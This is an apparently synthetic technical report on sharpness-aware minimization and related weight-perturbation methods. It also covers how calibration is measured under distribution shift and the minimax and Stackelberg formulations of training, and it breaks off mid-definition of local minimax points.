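# Worst-case weight perturbation, Bayesian weight noise and calibrated robustness in neural networks

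## Weights, calibration and distribution shift

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a collection of examples, and in ordinary use the weights then stay fixed. Weight perturbation means changing them during training or testing. Researchers mainly either search for the most damaging change within some limit or draw the change at random, as in Bayesian methods, which treat the weights as uncertain quantities with a probability distribution. Either kind of change can be used in training so that the network learns weights that still work well when changed slightly.

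Some researchers claim that such methods do more than improve a network's fit. For instance, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that one such method keeps a network's confidence in line with its accuracy even on corrupted images. Judging such claims requires a few definitions and a little mathematics.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

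Let θ be the list of all d weights in the network. A classifier takes an input x, such as a photograph, and computes one raw score, or logit, for each of K classes. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

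The loss L(θ) is the average penalty over the training examples. For classifiers, the usual penalty is the negative log-likelihood (NLL, or cross-entropy), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct class. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. Standard training takes many small steps in the opposite direction, estimating g from a small batch of examples at each step.

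Slopes themselves change from place to place. The Hessian H, a d × d table of second derivatives, records how. For a small weight change ε,

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε.

Multiplying an eigenvector of H by H only stretches, shrinks or flips it. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the loss curves in the eigenvector's direction. "Sharpness" here means the largest eigenvalue, unless another measure is named. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues.

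Suppose a network has two weights and sits at a minimum with Hessian eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 9 × 0.01 = 0.045 along the steep direction and by 0.005 along the shallow one. The average over all directions is 0.025. The largest eigenvalue determines the worst case, and the trace determines the average. The worst case here is less than twice the average, but in a network with millions of weights, where a few directions are steep and the rest nearly flat, the worst step could raise the loss thousands of times more than a typical one.

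### Three things that can move

A network's inputs, its weights and the source of its data can all change. An attacker who edits a photograph changes one input from x to x + δ. A hardware fault or a training algorithm changes the weights from θ to θ + ε. In distribution shift, the source of the data changes, so a network trained on examples from a distribution P receives examples from a different distribution Q.

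An attacker can tailor δ to each photograph, whereas a single ε acts on every input. If the first layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, shifting any one nonzero input x by δ has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W, but that weight change generally affects other inputs differently. A network that tolerates weight changes is therefore not guaranteed to tolerate changed inputs, let alone a new Q. Experiments are needed to show whether tolerating weight changes helps in practice.

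Weights, calibration and distribution shift can each be studied under the worst change or the average one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness for inputs. Corruption robustness is the average accuracy over corruptions c, such as blur or snow, weighted by how often each occurs: E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where f(x) is the prediction and y the right label. Adversarial robustness is the lowest accuracy under a small distortion δ within a budget b: the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over ‖δ‖ < b.

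The worst-case loss is the maximum of L(θ + ε) over all perturbations ε of the weights θ with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to lower it. The expected loss is the mean of L(θ + ε) when ε is drawn from a stated distribution, and variational training lowers it while also learning the distribution. Tests of distribution shift in the data also use both averages and worst cases. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test datasets, typically scores a model by its average error when the test data come from new places, but by its error on the group where it does worst when the groups are familiar and only their proportions change.

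### Calibration and how to measure it

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. This definition covers only the top class. A stricter one requires the full vector of K class probabilities to be calibrated, which matters when the second or third most likely outcome would be dangerous.

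Nobody can check the condition exactly from finite data, since almost no two predictions share the same confidence. The common workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (|B|/n) × |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|,

a sum over bins B, where |B| is the number of predictions in the bin and n the total.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 48 of those are right, so accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The other forty have confidence 0.70, and 28 are right, so accuracy is 0.70 and the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

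The NLL measures the same overconfidence differently. If the task has only two classes, each right answer at confidence 0.95 contributes 0.05 and each wrong one contributes 3.00, for an average of 0.64 over the group of sixty. If the network had given the same sixty answers a confidence of 0.80, the average would have improved to 0.50 with the same predictions.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 lowers all the confidences but keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. A single temperature can correct a general tendency to overconfidence, but not much else. In the example, T ≈ 2.1 would lower the 0.95 group to 0.80, which matches its accuracy, but it would also lower the 0.70 group, which was already calibrated, to about 0.60. The ECE would therefore fall only to about 0.04.

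That was often enough for the networks of 2017. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet, a convolutional image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling cut it to 1.26%. A much more flexible correction, which applies a full matrix to the logits, raised the ECE to 25.49%, which they attributed to overfitting. They also gave a plausible explanation for the overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the training loss by raising its confidence. During one late stretch of training on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the NLL on test data got worse.

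These figures are now out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models and found that several newer families, notably those without convolutions, were both accurate and well calibrated. A method that improves the calibration of an old ResNet may therefore improve that of these newer models much less.

### What ECE misses

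A network can have a low ECE and still be useless. If 60% of examples belong to class 1, a model that gives class 1 a probability of 60% for every input has an ECE of zero. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists this first among seven weaknesses of ECE. The NLL is less vulnerable to this problem because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score on average. The Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), is also a proper scoring rule. But both scores mix accuracy with calibration, so neither can fully replace ECE.

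Wide bins can hide miscalibration. If 34 of the forty predictions at confidence 0.70 in the example were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.15, while the other would still be overconfident by 0.15. With two bins, the ECE would be 0.15. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the errors would nearly cancel, giving an accuracy of 0.82, a mean confidence of 0.85 and an ECE of 0.03.

Narrow bins can create apparent miscalibration through sampling noise. With 25 predictions in a bin, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.10 if the true accuracy is 0.5, but only about 0.04 if it is 0.95. This noise adds to ECE, so the inflation is larger for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues showed that this can reverse a conclusion. Within one family of networks, after temperature scaling, ECE rose or fell with classification error depending on the number of bins. This complicates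 any comparison in which the training method changes accuracy as well as calibration.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator, binned or not, can have a finite-sample guarantee of approaching the true squared version of ECE without assumptions about the data.

How much the number of bins matters in practice varies. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the language model GPT-5.2 stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 while answering exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and its ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. The stated values clustered on a few round numbers, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many answers into a different bin. By contrast, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which compares correction methods for networks that label every pixel of an image, found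 that the ranking of methods was stable from 20 to 50 bins. A method that halves ECE has probably improved calibration, but a reduction of a tenth may only reflect the choice of bins, so it is useful to report NLL or Brier scores as well.

### Kinds of shift

Tests of behaviour under shift use three sorts of data, and results on one do not carry over automatically to the others.

Synthetic corruptions are the most common test of distribution shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) at five severities to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a recognition task with 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes. The corruptions are meant to be used only for testing, not for training. They are useful because researchers can increase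 the severity in steps without changing the correct labels. ImageNet-C's main score is based only on errors, so calibration has to be measured separately.

WILDS contains ten datasets with natural shifts, which arise in real-world data, such as shifts across hospitals, cameras, countries and users. In its tumour-detection task, Camelyon17, standard training gave 93.2% accuracy on tissue slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Part of such a drop may only reflect harder slides at the new hospital. Where the data allowed it, Koh and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the test data fixed and adding some examples from the new source to the training set. For detecting wheat heads in photographs of fields, accuracy was 63.3% with those examples and 49.6% without, so the shift itself lowers accuracy substantially in that task. However, they selected datasets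 that showed a large drop and set aside several real shifts that caused little, so WILDS can't be used to estimate how often natural shifts cause large drops.

Koh and colleagues also warn that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not necessarily transfer to real shifts. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about calibration in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Most earlier studies of calibration under shift had used only corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images.

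The remaining kind is input from unrelated classes, such as house numbers shown to a network trained only on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates this semantic shift, which brings new categories, from covariate shift, which changes the appearance of familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) gives the example of a blurry dog, which the network should still label as a dog. For a house number, none of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct.

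Detecting unrelated inputs is a yes-or-no problem that requires only a score that separates them from familiar ones. A network with confidence 0.99 on every familiar image and 0.90 on every unrelated one is a perfect detector, even if it is poorly calibrated and only 70% of its 0.99 predictions are right. A network's confidence can also match its accuracy on blurred dogs and still be very high on unrelated images such as house numbers. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) treats calibration and detection as separate tasks because calibration does not consider examples outside the training classes.

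*Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) extends calibration to cover both, on the reasoning that every prediction on an unrelated input is wrong, so the lowest confidence is best. This is coherent, but softmax confidence over K classes cannot fall below 1/K, so a ten-class network can never have an ECE below 0.10 on these inputs. Reporting detection separately seems cleaner.

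### Calibrated robustness

This report uses "calibrated robustness" as a working term. A model has it if its accuracy holds up under distribution shift and its confidence still matches that accuracy, without refitting on the shifted data. The term applies to shifted inputs that still belong to known classes.

Robustness and calibration don't always occur together. A network's accuracy might fall only from 90% on clean images to 88% on foggy ones while every prediction has a confidence of 0.99. That network is robust, but its ECE in fog is 0.11. Another network's accuracy might fall from 90% to 50% while its confidence drops to 0.50 on every image. It is perfectly calibrated in fog, but half its answers are wrong. A user who can hand doubtful cases to a person might still prefer the second network, because its low confidence is a usable warning.

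Refitting on the new data is banned because it makes the test too easy. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that with enough labelled examples of the new data, one can measure the mismatch and adjust for it. A deployed system usually has no such labels. A temperature fitted on ordinary held-out data is allowed, but Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out and test data come from the same distribution, which does not hold under shift.

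Calibrated robustness is a matter of degree, with no agreed threshold, so comparing two training methods requires at least their accuracy and calibration under each shift, plus the same scores on clean data as a baseline. If one method is more accurate and the other is better calibrated, the choice depends on how serious errors are. Minderer and colleagues considered an example on ordinary ImageNet images in which the user may ignore a low-confidence prediction for a fixed penalty. One network's error rate was 0.08 lower, while the other's ECE was 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%. But its advantage in accuracy was about nine times the other's advantage in calibration, so the example doesn't show which method to prefer when two have similar accuracy but very different calibration.

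## Training against the worst nearby weights

If a network's loss is low everywhere within distance ρ of its weights, no weight change of that size can do much damage. The most direct way to look for such weights is to train on the worst-case loss itself:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

The inner maximisation finds the perturbation ε, within a ball of radius ρ around the current weights θ, that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation adjusts θ to reduce this worst-case loss. The problem is also a sequential game, in which θ is chosen first and ε is chosen in response.

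Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this objective into a practical algorithm, SAM. They wanted to improve generalisation, meaning lower loss on new data from the same source. They motivated the objective with a theorem that, with high probability and under some technical conditions, bounds the loss on new data by the worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with ‖θ‖²/ρ². The theorem guarantees little in practice. For 10 million weights and 50,000 training examples, the extra term exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, unless ‖θ‖ is below about 0.07ρ. The evidence that SAM works therefore has to come from experiments.

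### One step uphill

Nobody can find the exact maximum over millions of weights at every training step. SAM uses the first-order expansion instead:

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε.

Only the term gᵀε depends on ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖g‖‖ε‖, and so at most ρ‖g‖. It reaches that value only when ε points in the direction of g and has length ρ. The approximate answer is therefore

ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.

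Training now needs the gradient of L(θ + ε̂) with respect to θ. By the chain rule, this is the gradient of L at the shifted point plus a term for how ε̂ changes with θ. That term involves the Hessian, and Foret and colleagues dropped it to save time. If ε̂ were the exact and only maximiser, the term would be zero, because a small shift of the maximiser within the ball has no first-order effect on the loss. But ε̂ is a one-step approximation, so dropping the term adds a second approximation. When the researchers kept the term in a trial on CIFAR-10, test error went up, and they could not explain why.

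The algorithm repeats five lines:

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at θ.
3. Set ε̂ = ρg/‖g‖.
4. Compute the gradient g′ of the same batch's loss at θ + ε̂.
5. Go back to θ and replace it with θ − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

Lines 2 and 4 each require a full forward and backward pass through the network. Ordinary training needs only one such pass per update, so SAM roughly doubles the computation. Some variants reduce this by using the extra gradient less often. *Enhancing Sharpness-Aware Minimization by Learning Perturbation Radius* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including LookSAM, which takes a SAM step only once every five updates.

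### The results of 2020 and after

On the CIFAR datasets, Foret and colleagues compensated for SAM's extra computation by letting ordinary training run for up to twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and reporting its best score. SAM still had lower error in every comparison. With the strongest data augmentation, it cut the test error of a WideResNet, a wide convolutional network, from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it cut the best error of a 152-layer ResNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. The largest gains came with wrong labels. When 80% of CIFAR-10's training labels were randomised, ordinary training reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test images and SAM reached 77.9%.

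Foret and colleagues also reported several records with other networks, including an error of 11.39% on ImageNet for a very large pretrained network fine-tuned with SAM. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and SAM is the baseline for its successors. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and measured 78.55% accuracy with ordinary training, 80.93% with SAM and 81.24% with their own variant, XSAM. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore came from the original one-step method. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, accuracy was 77.04% with SAM and 77.22% with XSAM.

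### How far one step falls short

SAM's single gradient step can miss most of the worst-case increase in loss. Suppose a network has two weights and the loss L = ½(100w₁² + w₂²). At the current weights (0, 1), the loss is 0.5 and the gradient (100w₁, w₂) is (0, 1). With ρ = 0.1, SAM therefore moves to (0, 1.1), where the loss is 0.605.

But the loss curves a hundred times more strongly along w₁, so moving in that direction raises it more, even though the slope there starts at zero. For a perturbation (a, b) on the edge of the ball, a² = 0.01 − b², so the loss is 1 + b − 49.5b². This is highest at b = 1/99, where a is about ±0.0995 and the loss is about 1.005. SAM's step raises the loss by 0.105, while the worst perturbation in the ball raises it by 0.505.

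Extra steps of gradient ascent would not help from this starting point, because the gradient has no w₁ component anywhere on the line w₁ = 0. They do help if the starting point is even slightly off the line. From (0.001, 1), one step of length 0.1 reaches a loss of 0.61, two steps of 0.05 reach 0.64, and four steps of 0.025 reach 0.72. The true maximum is about 1.015.

Slope can raise the loss by ρ‖g‖ and curvature by up to ½ρ²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so as a rough rule, curvature dominates once ‖g‖ falls below ½ρλ. That tends to happen late in training, as gradients shrink. Foret and colleagues found that one ascent step was nearly as good as several for most of the training run, but less so near the end. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022), Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one ascent step with 100 on trained networks. For an ordinarily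 trained network on CIFAR-10, with batches of 1,024 images, the 100-step search found an increase in loss up to ten times as large.

At an exact minimum the step is undefined, because g = 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The ball still has a worst point. In the example, the loss is 0 at (0, 0) but 0.5 at (±0.1, 0). As Si and Yun (2023) explain in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, implementations add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹², to the denominator. The perturbation is then zero, and SAM stays at the minimum however steep the surroundings are. But just beside the minimum, dividing by ‖g‖ turns even a very small gradient into a step of full length ρ.

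### Choices that change the objective

The radius ρ controls how strongly SAM penalizes curvature, and as ρ approaches zero, SAM becomes ordinary training. Foret and colleagues recommend a default of 0.05. This is the length of the whole perturbation, so in a network with 10 million weights, the typical weight moves by about 0.00002.

Results can depend heavily on the radius. With 80% of the labels randomised, a two-stage version of SAM had a validation error of 21% at ρ = 0.05, but 73% at 0.02 and 56% at 0.1. (The appendix of Foret and colleagues labels these figures as accuracies, but they match the test errors.) Researchers usually train with several radii and keep the best. Wang and colleagues instead adjust ρ during training, using gradient steps to reduce the squared difference between validation and training loss. Their method replaces the search over radii with a single run, but it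 needs validation data and two further gradients at every update, so each update takes about twice as much computation as SAM's.

A second choice is the shape of the ball. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, with the loss (ab − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. At such a minimum the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for (1, 1) and about 200 for (10, 0.1). With a round ball, the second minimum therefore appears about fifty times sharper than the first, even though the function is the same.

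Adaptive SAM (ASAM), which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its size. As Wang and colleagues set it out, the perturbation must satisfy ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ, where T is a diagonal matrix. For ordinary layers, its entries are the absolute values of the weights plus a small constant ξ, which keeps a weight near zero from being unable to move. For convolutional layers, all the weights in one filter share the filter's length as their scale. Writing ε = Tu turns the stretched ball back into a round one, ‖u‖ ≤ ρ, and the derivation of SAM's step then gives

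ε̂ = ρT²g/‖Tg‖.

If ξ is negligible, the rescaled curvature in the example is 4 at both points, as it should be for identical functions. ASAM doesn't remove every such problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that classification losses also depend on the overall scale of the weights, because larger weights can produce larger logits without changing the predicted classes.

The last choice is how many examples share a perturbation. The objective at the start of this section uses one ε for the entire training set, while SAM computes one per batch. When Foret and colleagues split a batch across several processors, each processor computed its own ε. They named the resulting measure m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples that share an ε. The corresponding objective takes the maximum of L_S(θ + ε) over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ for each group S of m examples, then averages these maxima over the groups.

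The test is harsher when smaller groups of examples each get their own perturbation. Suppose two examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is zero, so to first order no shared perturbation raises the average loss. If each example gets its own perturbation of length ρ, both losses can rise by ρ. In general, the average of separate maxima is at least as high as the maximum of the average, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*.

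The harshest version, m = 1, perturbs the weights separately for each example, so a batch of N examples takes 2N forward and 2N backward passes. Zhou and colleagues approximate it with one shared perturbation that gives more weight to examples whose gradients change quickly. They estimate the example weights by comparing the losses after adding random noise to θ and after subtracting the same noise. This takes three extra forward passes and added 18% to SAM's compute on average. Their derivation makes the drastic simplification that each example's loss curves only along its own gradient.

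### Does SAM work because it approximates the worst case?

The obvious explanation of SAM's success is that lowering the worst-case loss leads to flatter minima, which generalise better. Part of this is well supported. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. They also found that perturbing the weights along the gradient gave higher test accuracy than a random perturbation of the same length, so the direction matters.

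But a closer approximation of the worst case mostly doesn't help more, although it should if the approximation is the source of the benefit. Foret and colleagues trained networks with one to five ascent steps per update. On CIFAR-10, the sharpness that the search found at the end of training rose from 0.17 with one step to 2.26 with five, while test error was 2.77% in both cases. On CIFAR-100, test error fell from 16.72% to 16.60%, a real but tiny gain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried ten steps and saw no noticeable improvement. Their best radius on CIFAR-10 moved from 0.1 to 0.05, as one would expect if a stronger search acts like a larger ball.

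The size of the groups matters much more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared ordinary training with three kinds of weight perturbation: random, worst-case over the full training set, and worst-case over groups of 128 examples. Only the groups of 128 improved test error substantially. This result fits poorly with the theorem behind SAM. The proof starts from random perturbations and then replaces their average effect with the maximum, which only loosens the bound. Using a separate maximum for each group loosens it further, so going by the bound, groups of 128 should generalise worst of the three.

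They also tested two simpler explanations for the advantage of small groups. A single ascent step is more accurate when fewer examples share it, but the failure of ten-step training suggests that this accuracy isn't what helps. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch, also behaves differently in small groups, but the advantage persisted when they replaced it with a layer that does not depend on the batch.

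Flatness does not reliably predict how well a network generalises. One network trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 had a flatter minimum than a network trained normally on batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. The comparison changes the batch size as well as the method, and among networks with the same batch size, m-sharpness did rank SAM and ordinary training correctly. Sharpness therefore carries some information about generalisation but cannot fully explain it.

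Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that SAM's benefit lies in its implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to end at particular solutions among the many that fit the data. They analyse this in a diagonal linear network, a toy model that predicts βᵀx, where each entry of β is the difference of two squared weights. When the model fits all its data, every example's gradient is zero, and so is SAM's perturbation, which they do not divide by ‖g‖. This holds for every perfect fit, so any difference in which one SAM reaches must come from the path that training takes.

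In this model, gradient descent tends to find a sparse β, with few nonzero entries, when the starting weights are small, and less so when they are larger. SAM behaves as if the starting weights had been multiplied by about exp(−ρΔ), which shrinks them. For d inputs and n examples, the entries of Δ typically add up to about d times the loss accumulated over training if each example has its own perturbation, but only d/n times that loss if all examples share one. Sharing each perturbation among fewer examples therefore favours sparse solutions more strongly, which helps when the true β is sparse.

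This account explains why m matters, which the worst-case account struggles to do, but it relies on diagonal linear networks, which are much simpler than a ResNet. *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024) argues that such networks lack scale invariance, the property that scaling one set of weights up and another down leaves the problem unchanged, and that the benefit of small groups is still not fully understood. For deep networks, the support is indirect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched from ordinary training to SAM for only about the last 10% of epochs, and test error still fell clearly. The weights ended in the same basin of the loss as before the switch, so SAM does not need to steer training towards a distant region early on.

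Extra ascent steps make the adversary stronger but bring almost no benefit. This counts against one defense of the worst-case view, which is that smaller groups could be succeeding because they also make the adversary stronger.

Chen and Zhou answer that SAM computes the gradient g′ at θ + ε̂ and applies it back at θ, rather than moving directly away from θ + ε̂. It is therefore g′ that needs to point from θ towards the highest loss nearby. For a quadratic loss, g′ = g + ρHg/‖g‖, which amplifies the gradient most in the directions where the loss curves most. In the earlier example, at (0.001, 1), g is (0.1, 1) and g′ is about (1.1, 1.1). A step of length 0.1 along g reaches a loss of 0.61, whereas one along g′ reaches 0.83. SAM's update is thus a better response to the worst case than its perturbation suggests. Chen and Zhou prove a similar result for quadratics that curve upwards in every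 direction, as long as the step is long enough and g′ is not parallel to g. The second condition excludes the starting point (0, 1), where SAM misses the steep direction.

With several ascent steps, the path can bend. The gradient at its end may point towards high loss from there, but in an irrelevant direction when applied at θ. On this view, multi-step SAM fails because it misuses the result of its search. Chen and Zhou illustrated the bending on a two-dimensional test function, which shows that it can happen but not how often it does in networks.

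XSAM is their remedy. It takes the plane that contains the total ascent step and the final gradient, measures the loss in 20 to 40 directions at a set distance from θ, and moves the weights away from the highest. The best direction changes slowly, so one search per epoch is enough and the added cost is negligible. They compared the two methods using an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, dividing the same total radius among the ascent steps:

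| Ascent steps | SAM, accuracy | XSAM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.93% ± 0.11 | 81.27% ± 0.07 |
| 2 | 80.91% ± 0.10 | 81.44% ± 0.09 |
| 4 | 80.65% ± 0.26 | 81.37% ± 0.24 |

These figures support the reply only modestly. XSAM estimates the worst direction more faithfully and gains 0.3 to 0.7 points, but it also has an additional radius to tune. SAM's decline at four steps is about as large as the reported spread. None of this explains why a perturbation shared by the full training set barely helps, which remains the best evidence against the simple worst-case account.

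### Convergence at a fixed radius

SAM may not converge, although a method that minimised the worst-case loss should. This can happen with the steep weight of the earlier example taken alone, with loss 50w₁², ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.005. At w₁ = 1/30, SAM evaluates the gradient 0.1 further uphill, where it is 13.3, and the update moves the weight to −1/30. The next update moves it back, and the weight alternates between these two values indefinitely. Ordinary gradient descent would halve w₁ at every step.

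Si and Yun analysed SAM as people normally use it, with a constant ρ and a full-length perturbation. They showed that SAM converges when the loss is strongly convex (a bowl whose curvature stays above some positive value), each gradient uses all the data, and the learning rate is smaller for longer runs. After T steps, the gap between the best loss so far and the minimum shrinks roughly as 1/T², which is slower than the exponential convergence of ordinary gradient descent.

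Their other guarantees are weaker. For smooth losses that are not convex, their bound on the average squared gradient contains a term β²ρ², where β limits the curvature, and this term never shrinks. They used a sine-shaped loss whose peaks are 1.2ρ apart to show that the term is unavoidable. An uphill step of length ρ can pass over the nearest peak, so that SAM uses a gradient from the far side and settles on a slope. With random batches, SAM can stay at a distance proportional to ρ from the minimum even when the loss is strongly convex, and if the loss is only convex, it can get stuck at an arbitrarily high value.

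Shrinking ρ during training can restore convergence. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that SAM without the division by ‖g‖ then converges at the usual rate for training on random batches. But Si and Yun observe that SAM with a tiny ρ is almost the same as ordinary training.

The practical danger seems small. Si and Yun's main counterexamples are one-dimensional functions built for the purpose. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs, SAM reached a higher training loss than ordinary training (0.0034 against 0.0013) but a lower test error (3.94% against 4.75%). Distance from the minimum of L is also an odd way to judge SAM, because its stated objective is the worst-case loss, which may have its minimum elsewhere.

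SAM's failure to settle may be useful. On the loss (ab − 1)², Si and Yun show that SAM moves along the curve of minima to the flattest one, (1, 1). Without the division by ‖g‖, the perturbation shrinks with the gradient, and training stops at a nearby minimum. But real networks don't seem to depend on this drift. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the division and retuned ρ, test error rose only from 3.94% to 4.15% on CIFAR-10 and from 19.22% to 19.30% on CIFAR-100.

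## Minimax and Stackelberg forms of the game

In the game behind SAM, a learner chooses the weights and an adversary chooses the perturbation. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. What counts as a solution depends partly on who moves first, and we need to define it before asking how well SAM's single uphill step works.

### Nash, minimax and Stackelberg solutions

Let f(θ, ε) be the loss when the learner chooses θ and the adversary chooses ε. For SAM, f(θ, ε) = L(θ + ε).

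A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, ε*) where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. With θ* fixed, no allowed ε gives a higher loss than ε*, and with ε* fixed, no θ gives a lower loss than θ*. The definition does not require either player to move first.

A minimax solution is a θ that minimises the worst-case loss, max over ε of f(θ, ε). It is the safest choice for a learner who expects the adversary to see θ before choosing ε.

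In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, knowing that a follower will see the choice and give its best reply. Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the idea in the 1930s, according to *Beyond backpropagation* (Zucchet and Sacramento, 2022), a review of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. If the game is zero-sum and the learner leads, the Stackelberg and minimax solutions are the same. They can differ if the game is not zero-sum, because the follower's best reply may not be the worst one for the leader.

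### Why the order matters

In an example with a single weight w, the loss is L = ½λw², where λ > 0, and the adversary can shift w by any ε with |ε| ≤ ρ. The loss after the shift is ½λ(w + ε)².

If the learner commits first, the adversary pushes w further from zero, and the loss becomes ½λ(|w| + ρ)². The learner's best choice is w = 0, which gives a value of ½λρ². If the adversary commits first, the learner picks w = −ε, which cancels the shift and makes the loss zero. Moving second is an advantage here, and it is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, because the maximum over ε of the minimum over θ is at most the minimum over θ of the maximum over ε.

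This game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The learner's best reply is always w = −ε, and the adversary can then raise the loss by changing ε. If the players alternate best replies starting from ε = ρ, the learner moves to −ρ, the adversary to −ρ, the learner to ρ and the adversary to ρ, and the cycle repeats. The loss alternates between 0 and 2λρ².

Now let the adversary commit first, but to a coin toss between +ρ and −ρ that the learner can't see. The average loss is

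½ × ½λ(w + ρ)² + ½ × ½λ(w − ρ)² = ½λ(w² + ρ²).

The learner can do no better than w = 0, and the value is ½λρ² again. The pair (w = 0, fair coin) is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, which allow players to randomise. The adversary's strategy is now a noise distribution over weight changes, with all its probability at the ends of the allowed range. Uniform noise between −ρ and ρ would cause only a third of the expected loss, because its mean square is ρ²/3.

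The adversary's coin toss restores the value because the loss is convex in w. Network losses are not convex, so a randomising adversary may not reach it. For example, if the loss is 1 − cos(w + ε) and ρ = π, the adversary can shift any fixed w to a peak, where the loss is 2. But if the adversary first commits to a distribution of shifts, either w = 0 or w = π gives an average loss of at most 1, since the two losses add up to 2 for every ε. The learner gains by randomising in this game, because tossing a fair coin between 0 and π gives an average loss of exactly 1 against every shift, while any fixed weight has a worst-case loss of 2.

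Similarly, for attacks on inputs, *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (Gao, Liu and Yu, 2022) describes earlier work in which the game between a classifier and an attacker had no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, while mixed strategies gave more robust classifiers.

### Local minimax points

Gradient methods search only near the current weights, so it is useful to have a local notion of a solution. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed one in 2020, the local minimax point. A pair (θ*, ε*) qualifies if, for every small enough distance δ and all θ and ε within δ of θ* and ε*,

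f(θ*, ε) ≤ f(θ*, ε*) ≤ max over ‖ε′ − ε*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(θ, ε′),

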